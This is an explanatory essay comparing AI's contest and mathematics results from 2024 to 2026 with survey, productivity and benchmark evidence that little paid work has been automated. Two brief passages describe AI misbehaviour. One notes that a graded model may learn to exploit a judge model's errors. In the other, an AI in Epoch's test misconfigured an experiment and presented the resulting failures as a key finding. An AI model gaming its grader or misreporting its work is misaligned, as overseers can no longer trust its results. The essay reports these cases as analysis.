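# Why AI that wins contests has automated little real-world work

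## The contest record and the economic record, 2024 to 2026

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Between 2024 and 2026, systems built on them went from a silver-medal score at the mathematics olympiad for high school students to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Over roughly the same years, most business executives surveyed by economists said that AI had changed neither their firms' productivity nor the number of people they employed. Both claims are fairly well supported. Researchers have proposed many explanations for the gap and disagree about how long it will last.

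A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a task, excluding the cost of training it. Contest-level performance means matching top human competitors in a mathematics, programming or similar contest. Automation means that a machine does work to an acceptable standard in place of a person, so helping a person work faster does not count.

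### Contests and benchmarks

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a silver medal. Both were specialised systems that combined a language model with classic search algorithms. A year later OpenAI reported that a general-purpose language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model worked under the contestants' conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or outside help, and former medallists graded its answers. Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the score when the company announced it. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops the proof-checking language Lean, lists a gold for the company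 Harmonic and a silver for ByteDance at the same olympiad.

Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the model behind the company's IMO result had received "very little IMO-specific work", and that the same training system was also used for its general-purpose agent and for the entry that narrowly lost to a human in a programming contest. A chess computer that beats the world champion doesn't automate office work because it can only play chess. If Tworek's account is right, that explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI's model.

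At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a team contest for university students, OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch's own reviews found severe flaws in some common benchmarks, but flawed scoring seems unlikely to explain such a large rise in 14 months.

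### From contest problems to open problems

Research problems, unlike contest problems, have no known answers, so a claim to have solved one is worth little until somebody has checked it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The claim was quickly refuted, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website where the list appears, explained that "open" there means only that he knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed.

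The claims of autumn 2026 are of a different kind, though outsiders have checked some much more thoroughly than others. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mathematicians told NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but could learn little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the result more narrowly, saying that it resolves a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts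 on the fluid. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that, months later, human checking of this proof was still less advanced than that of the Riemann proof.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. Dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant and a group may cover more than one problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by the independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, but International Business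 Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the panel had not endorsed them. The second account is easier to believe, since Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the panel's job as advising on how to release results. Many of the proofs come with versions in Lean that a computer can check, and OpenAI says the rest may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, cautioned that people should treat the claims about single agents and single prompts as unverified until others can run the model.

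The best-verified claim, and the most famous, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a particular function and, through them, the distribution of the prime numbers. Anthropic had earlier published a weaker result about the same function, which its model Claude reached after being asked to work on the hypothesis itself. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version for human readers.

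Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the statement at the top of a file, but reviewers must check separately that the statement is really the Riemann hypothesis and that no one has slipped in an extra assumption. The Hindustan Times expected this to take weeks, but it took about a day. On 21 November, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's standard mathematics library, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran several independent checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere. The Russian-language account *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that two comparison tools matched the theorems to their accepted definitions, and that Sutherland's public log showed a few supplementary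 checks still running on 22 November. The library also proves a generalised form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider classes of function.

So the proof is almost certainly right, but as of December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says that no one fully understands the argument yet. That includes Alpöge, who chose the approach and supplied a key idea but says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

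### What firms report

The central economic document is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The executives were asked whether their firm used AI, how it had affected the firm over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. About 69% of the firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no impact on employment or productivity.

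This result is strong but has limits. Executives judged their own firms, and they may not have known about effects confined to one department. For much of the three years, the available systems were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Use was also shallow. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. A firm can be among the 69% and still have handed almost none of its work to AI.

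The same executives expect slightly larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. If the 1.4% is a total for the whole period, it comes to a little under half a percentage point a year. That would be a respectable contribution from a single technology, but far less than AI's performance in mathematics would suggest. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

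A second survey had somewhat more positive results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned nearly 750 corporate executives and found gains in labour productivity, largest in finance and high-skill services. More than half of the firms had invested in AI. The two surveys can both be right, since large gains at a few firms can produce a positive average while most firms see none. Executives also perceived larger gains than the economists could measure. Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because revenue arrives later than the improvement in the work. Another possibility is that people overestimate how much a new tool helps them. The survey's abstract doesn't include enough information to tell which explanation is right, but the gap would close over time only if the cause is delayed revenue.

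### The national productivity figures

If AI were doing a large share of the work in an economy, output per hour should rise sharply. In the third quarter of 2026, labour productivity in the US nonfarm business sector grew at an annualised rate of 3.6%, according to official data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose at a rate of 3.7% while hours worked hardly changed. Taken alone, these figures look like the start of such a rise.

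The annualised rate should not be taken alone, because it projects one quarter's growth, noise included, over a whole year. Growth over the full year was a much more ordinary 2.1%, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) shows a similar gap a year earlier, with growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9% annualised but 1.9% on the year. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives revised annual figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Productivity growth therefore slowed slightly, to 2.1%, in the year to autumn 2026, the same months in which the mathematical results arrived.

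Productivity has nonetheless grown faster in this business cycle than in the last, at 2.2% a year against 1.5%. AI can hardly account for all of the increase, because the current cycle began in the last quarter of 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Goldman Sachs found in 2025 that the pickup was concentrated in technology and related industries, where the uses for AI are strongest, but called it "probably premature" to credit AI with the whole acceleration, according to Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*. A Reuters report in The Business Times said that a boom in AI spending had likely fuelled the growth of late 2025. But such spending doesn't show that AI is getting work done, since building a data centre adds to measured output during construction, however useful its machines later prove to be.

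Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that changes in labour and capital do not explain, is meant to exclude the effect of such investment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) finds no break in its recent trend. The lab follows twelve national indicators of whether AI is transforming the US economy. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Capital's share of income, one of the two, has risen, and labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But this shift is long-running and began before the current technology existed, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect.

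### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records provide the most serious evidence against the claim that little has changed. The Stanford lab and the research arm of the payroll company ADP follow a fixed sample of 25,000 US firms, which employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The economists rank more than 730 occupations by how much AI could take part in their tasks, then compare employment in the top and bottom fifths.

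Across all ages, employment has grown only modestly more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, by 1.1% a year since November 2022 compared with 2.0%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. By April 2026, when the sample ends, those rates compound to about 12% fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations and 7% more in the least exposed. Young software developers and customer service workers are among those whose employment has fallen. The pattern is stronger in occupations where people tend to delegate whole tasks to AI than in those where they work alongside it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

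Whether AI is the cause remains in dispute, and the lab presents the rival findings fairly. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work. The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation, because if AI were replacing young workers, the firms that push it hardest ought to show the largest losses.

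Even on the reading least favourable to young workers, the national totals would barely change, because people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022. A painful loss of entry-level jobs can therefore occur while nine in ten executives report no effect on employment.

### Ability, automation and output

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing ability with economic effects. Ability on a task means that a system can do the task under test conditions. A task is automated when a workplace hands it to the system and accepts the result without a person redoing it. To automate a job, an employer must do this for nearly everything the job involves, including unwritten duties. An effect on output also requires that somebody wants more of the product and that the time saved goes into something useful. Contests measure ability, while Yotzov and colleagues asked about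 productivity and employment. Task and job automation are measured less often, which is why the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from paid freelance projects, has drawn so much attention.

Mathematics shows how wide the gap can be between AI's ability and the automation of a job. Since November 2026, nobody can reasonably doubt the ability. Finding a proof is now partly automated, with Alpöge still choosing the direction. But *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, in The Week, quotes one newspaper as saying that the "mere act of producing the proofs was never the whole job". Mathematicians also explain, connect and teach, and for Navier–Stokes that work has hardly begun.

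Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi reported in late November 2026 that one user, Eli Tyre, had built software in two months with 70 hours of screen time and an ordinary subscription. Anthropic's model Fable estimated that the same work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. Nobody appears to have audited that estimate, so the hundredfold saving deserves some suspicion. Even if the estimate is right, no programmer lost a job over this, because Tyre would presumably never have spent $500,000 on the project. The gain to the economy is whatever the software is worth to its users. The newsletter also reports that purchases by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, from a base too small to affect the wider economy yet, though growth that fast could soon make these figures out of date.

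An explanation of the gap therefore has to identify where along this chain the work gets stuck, and on what. Obstacles also differ enormously in how long they last. The length of the Riemann proof looked like a serious obstacle to studying it, but by the end of November, according to the same newsletter, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Electricity and computers, on the other hand, took decades to change how businesses worked. Any proposed explanation should therefore also cover what would remove the obstacle and how fast that is happening.

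## How contest and benchmark tasks differ from paid work

The most direct explanation of the gap is that contest problems differ from paid work in ways that happen to suit AI, so a system can be very good at contests and still do paid work poorly.

### An olympiad problem and an engagement ring

The last problem of the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad fits into two lines. Let a and b be positive integers such that ab + 1 divides a² + b². Show that (a² + b²)/(ab + 1) is the square of an integer. The problem is notoriously hard, but its statement contains everything a contestant needs to know. A marker can tell whether a proof is correct or has a gap without judging its style. The contestant works alone for a few hours, and the only penalty for a wrong answer is lost points.

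In one commission from the Remote Labor Index, the client had an engagement ring with a rectangular (emerald-cut) stone and wanted to see it with a pointed oval (marquise) one, as a 3D model and as photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. The model Fable 5 made the best AI attempt. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* calls it much better than earlier models' work but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone were rounded and low-effort.

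The published summary of the ring brief doesn't mention prongs, and only somebody in the jewellery trade would notice the omission and know that they matter. There is also no single correct answer to compare the work with, since many different rings would satisfy the client. Projects in the index took professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than about 11.5. In ordinary freelance work, the client might also see a draft, change their mind and ask for revisions. Somebody may then cast the ring, and a bad prong can let the stone fall out.

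Length seems to matter least of these differences. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was very long, but the problem came with an exact statement and a program that could check every step. Models also do no worse on the Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer.

### Why progress follows the checkable tasks

The features that make a contest problem easy to mark also make it easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to produce more attempts like those that scored well. Developers repeat this over a large collection of problems. Researchers call a reward verifiable when a program can compute it by checking the attempt against something fixed, such as a known numerical answer, a set of software tests or the rules of Lean. Such checks take few resources,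 so developers can run enormous numbers of them.

The ring has no such reward. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, had three people judge each piece of AI work, and each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average. At that rate, grading a million attempts would take about 570,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 300 people. Developers can instead train a second model to imitate human judges, as they do for qualities such as helpfulness, but the model being graded may then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. Those mistakes can be large. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human judges did.

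A proof written in ordinary prose can't be checked automatically either, so former medallists had to grade OpenAI's olympiad answers. But experts agree far more readily on whether a proof is correct than on whether a ring is good.

Benchmarks also lean towards the subjects AI is best at, so much of the public record of AI progress concerns those subjects. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Wang and colleagues in which topics like mathematics and coding receive 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs.

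Moravec's paradox is an older form of the observation. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He thought this was because evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to people, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

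For tasks that depend on perception but have a checkable answer, Moravec's explanation from evolutionary age predicts that AI will keep struggling, while the explanation from verifiable rewards predicts quick improvement. One recent result favours the rewards explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 0.84 out of 1 on a test of reading printed string quartets, up from 0.19 for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A program can score such a test by counting the corrections that the transcription needs. This is a single result from the model's own maker, and it has no bearing on robots, for which Moravec may well still be right.

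### Benchmarks closer to work

Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks that look more like paid work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three: the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI; GDPval, from OpenAI; and APEX-Agents, from Mercor, which sells expert-written tasks.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
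|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 projects, mostly with visual output | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Origin | Freelancers' past projects | Experts devised them | Experts devised them, with revisions to make them harder for AI |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
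| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judging | Experts compare AI and human work | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI model checks the output against a rubric |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The Remote Labor Index has the best claim to realism. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. Of the 240 projects that passed review, 207 came from these freelancers, and the researchers found or commissioned the rest. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's work. Three judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where a majority of the judges say yes.

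In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 at which the professionals valued the whole set. Many of the failures had little to do with taste. More than a third of the AI deliverables were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files, and one agent delivered eight seconds of video where the client wanted eight minutes. The lack of a verifiable reward doesn't explain such failures well, because anyone can check the length of a video. It explains poor quality, the most common complaint at 45.6%, much better.

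By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported an interim figure of 16.1%, based on 218 of the projects. The rate rose sixfold in nine months, though better scaffolds and bigger budgets account for some of that. With so few projects, chance could move the rate by four or five points either way, but the rise is still large enough to take seriously.

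No later model seems to have a public score. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranks Fable 5 first and lists none of the models from autumn 2026. Outsiders can inspect only ten of the projects, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

GDPval covers more of the economy. OpenAI had experts write 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote from a price list while following certain international standards. The usual score is the share of tasks on which experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's or rate the two equally. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, that model scored 84.9%, up from the 74% that Brand and Burnham recorded in February.

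OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include no GDPval score. Mercor has run several models from summer 2026 on both GDPval's public tasks and its own extension of the benchmark. Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the extension, while Fable 5 scored 78.6% and 65.3%. The drop could mean that Mercor's tasks are harder or that the models were familiar with the public ones. Either way, the two models' ranking reversed, so a lead of a few points on GDPval is no longer strong evidence that a model is better at such work.

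APEX-Agents is the benchmark that most resembles an office. The agent has a file system with duplicate documents, half-finished projects and material about other clients, and it must work out which files matter. One task asks whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the files also include other countries' privacy laws. *APEX-Agents* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in January, reports that the best model completed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt. By June the best score on this measure was 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

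Scores after June are harder to interpret. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports a new leader at 43.5%, below the June record, so Mercor had probably changed the tasks or the scoring. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* gives 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, a model from autumn 2026. This is probably the average share of rubric items that the model meets, since Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* names that as the main measure for its ranking. A model can average 82% on this measure without fully completing any task, so these scores don't show that the success rate rose from 24% to 82% within a year.

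GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, 38.4% on APEX-Agents and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index requires visual and audio output, and the AI must match work that a professional delivered. These requirements probably matter more than untidy information, which can't explain the order of the scores because the Remote Labor Index supplies cleaner information than APEX-Agents.

### Whether full marks would mean automated jobs

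Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, argue that even very high scores on these benchmarks wouldn't mean AI had automated jobs. Each task starts with a single prompt and ends with a single delivery. In most jobs, people learn what a client or manager wants through repeated discussion, and they must consider their employer's policies and strategy. The benchmarks' developers also removed private data, which may have simplified the material. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI to change other professions much as coding agents changed programming, with people doing less of the work themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

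Mazeika and colleagues partly agree. They left out projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management, and they accept that an AI with full marks on their benchmark might still be worse than people at these. But they think an AI that could do all current remote work, without overfitting to it, would probably have general skills that carry over to new jobs. The main question is whether working with clients and colleagues is a separate ability or one that develops along with the others. Language models are already good at conversation, which supports the second view, but managing a project takes considerably more than that.

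No model has full marks yet, so nobody can test Epoch's argument directly, but Epoch has tested a similar one on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored AI systems by the standards Epoch applies to employees, on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it.

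The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. Astra holds the record on FrontierMath Tier 4, but in a pilot experiment it gave the models it was evaluating so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor would have to know the subject well to catch such an error.

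The result fits Epoch's argument but supports it less than it seems to. Burnham helped write both the argument and the test. More importantly, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always seem out of reach. The removed task may be the most informative one, because Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work while its staff still do the rest of their jobs.

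### A difference of degree

AI appears to have improved at paid work as well as at contest problems, which suggests that the two don't differ in kind. The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech. The study drew its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, keeping those for which a language model could plausibly cut the time needed by at least 10%. People with experience of the job rated the AI's output on a nine-point scale. An output counted as a success if a manager would find it at least "minimally sufficient" without edits.

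The preliminary results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the models' success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Averaged over models of different ages, success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Longer tasks were only a little harder, with a tenfold increase in length lowering success by about eight percentage points from the average of 60%. Newer models were better than older ones by roughly the same amount at every length.

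AI improved steadily at these tasks, although few of them could have had an automatic reward in training. Either skills from checkable problems carry over to other work, or developers have found other ways to train AI. So AI can't be improving only where a program can check the answer, though it may still improve faster there.

Mertens and colleagues set a low bar for success, so their study doesn't show that AI was close to doing these jobs. Their fitted curves imply that on a three-hour task the models produced minimally sufficient work about 60% of the time, but superior work only about 25% of the time. The tasks also came as written prompts, so the models had complete instructions and no colleagues to deal with. The low bar and the written prompts explain much of why AI could succeed at 65% of such tasks in the third quarter of 2025 but at only 2.5% of freelance projects that October.

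### What this implies about speed

If this explanation is right, the gap should close as developers learn to train on tasks that resemble work, and they have already begun. OpenAI says that it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and Mercor offers more than 50,000 expert-written tasks for licence. Cost is unlikely to stop them. Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce, or about $380 each. At that price, 50,000 tasks would cost about $19 million, a small sum for a leading AI company.

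The first results are uneven. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, where quality presumably depends on judgement, the score rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%. We would expect this pattern if rewards were still the constraint, though the comparison rests on the company's own tests.

Forecasts vary a good deal. Mertens and colleagues project that AI will succeed at 80% to 95% of most text-based tasks by 2029, at a minimally sufficient level, and that near-perfect success will take several more years. They regard this as a fast scenario because it assumes the recent pace continues. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes trying to automate his own job in February 2026. AI failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

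Progress on the Remote Labor Index looks faster. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the odds that the best system would complete a project rose about sevenfold, from 1 to 39 to roughly 1 to 5. If the odds rose by the same factor in each of the next two nine-month periods, the automation rate would reach nearly 60% in spring 2027 and about 90% at the start of 2028. Two measurements made with different scaffolds are a weak basis for a projection, but they make it risky to assume that freelance work of this kind is safe from automation for a decade.

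Some work will be much harder to turn into training tasks. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot and found that privacy and proprietary systems were the main barriers to saving more time, apart from inherent limits such as physical work. The same barriers would make it difficult for an AI company to copy a firm's records and software into a training environment. Delay is another problem. Mazeika and colleagues excluded search-engine optimisation, which aims to make a website rank higher in search results, because judges would have to wait to see whether it had succeeded. A developer training a model on such work would have to wait as well. Progress should therefore be quicker on commissions like the ring, which a client can judge on delivery, than on work whose quality only becomes clear months later.

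## Whether benchmark scores overstated competence

Benchmark scores may explain some of the gap between AI's contest wins and the little real-world work it has automated. A model can score well because it saw the answers during training, or because the tests and graders pass work that isn't good enough. A score can also be fair but measure a different skill from the one an employer needs. All three have happened, but they affect the size of the gap by very different amounts.

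### Answers seen in training

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its problems or answers were in a model's training data. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. It contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. The original fixes are public, so a model may well have been trained on them.

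OpenAI audited the benchmark and reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems and their answers in training. It later wrote in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that the benchmark no longer gave a meaningful signal about the ability to develop software. The audit did not establish how many points this exposure had added to the models' scores. To measure that, researchers would need a second set of equally hard problems that no model could have seen.

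In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) reused a 2016 statistics conference competition in which each team wrote one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets, without seeing the data. There was little risk of contamination because the organisers never released the entrants' code. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times. Three of the 20 programs didn't run, and five more made extreme errors, two of them larger than 100 billion standard deviations. Eight did about as well as middling entries from 2016, and none matched the best.

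Perrett and colleagues argue that benchmarks have exaggerated what language models can do. Their experiment is good evidence that the model was unreliable, but weaker evidence about contamination. They had no contaminated version of the task for comparison, so they can't show that the model did worse because the problem was new. Anyone who ran the worst programs once would have noticed that the results were absurd.

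### Tests that fail good work

Faulty tests can make a benchmark score too high or too low. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A test might require a particular function name that isn't in the problem description. Such tests lower the scores of models that work out a correct solution themselves and give an advantage to models that remember the original fix.

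OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents examined them, a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

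Most of the faults would make scores too low. Some tests enforce details that nobody asked for, and some descriptions omit requirements or mislead the model. Only tests that check too little let incomplete work pass, and the engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Even if every pass on those tasks was undeserved, a score of 80.3% would fall only to about 71%.

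The same figures also give reason to doubt high scores. If the engineers are right that 65.9% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little can't account for all of those passes, so the model must also have passed some tasks whose instructions were wrong or incomplete, through lucky guesses, good inferences from the surrounding code, or memory. The audit figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

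### Graders that pass bad work

Code can pass every test and still be something no project would want. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of this problem using SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The reviewers decided whether they would merge each change into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

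Such decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34%, for example, into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded their work than when the tests did. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while some broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

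METR doesn't claim the models couldn't produce mergeable work. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better prompts might have resolved many of the complaints about quality. The newest model studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The tasks were small, with human versions changing about 17 lines on average. METR also found signs that the merge rate was improving more slowly than the test score, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it compared only models that had led the field at release.

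The maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution for only one problem. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that strict tests are common, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and a test that could reject correct code may not have done so in METR's small sample. Strict tests may still have lowered the models' scores by several points.

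An AI grader can be even more lenient. The Center for AI Safety tuned its automated judge for the Remote Labor Index on four earlier models until it accepted about 3% of their projects, as human graders had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of projects from the newer GPT-5.5 and 18.8% from the newer Opus 4.8, two to three times as many as human graders did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

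The center's explanation is that judging a project takes much the same skill as doing it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to inspect the 3D file in the right program to see this, and an AI that operates such programs badly will miss the flaws. The published automation rates come from human judges, so they don't have this problem. APEX-Agents could have it because an AI model does the grading, though grading a legal memo against a rubric is probably easier than judging a bathroom design as a client would.

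### An hour on a benchmark and an hour in a laboratory

The largest discrepancy is between benchmark tasks and real work, and it would exist even without memorised answers or lenient graders. METR is best known for a chart of time horizons, which it estimates from software tasks that people have also done. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list by METR's own researchers of how these tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, and few include penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin therefore thinks we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers. The chart is also imprecise. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

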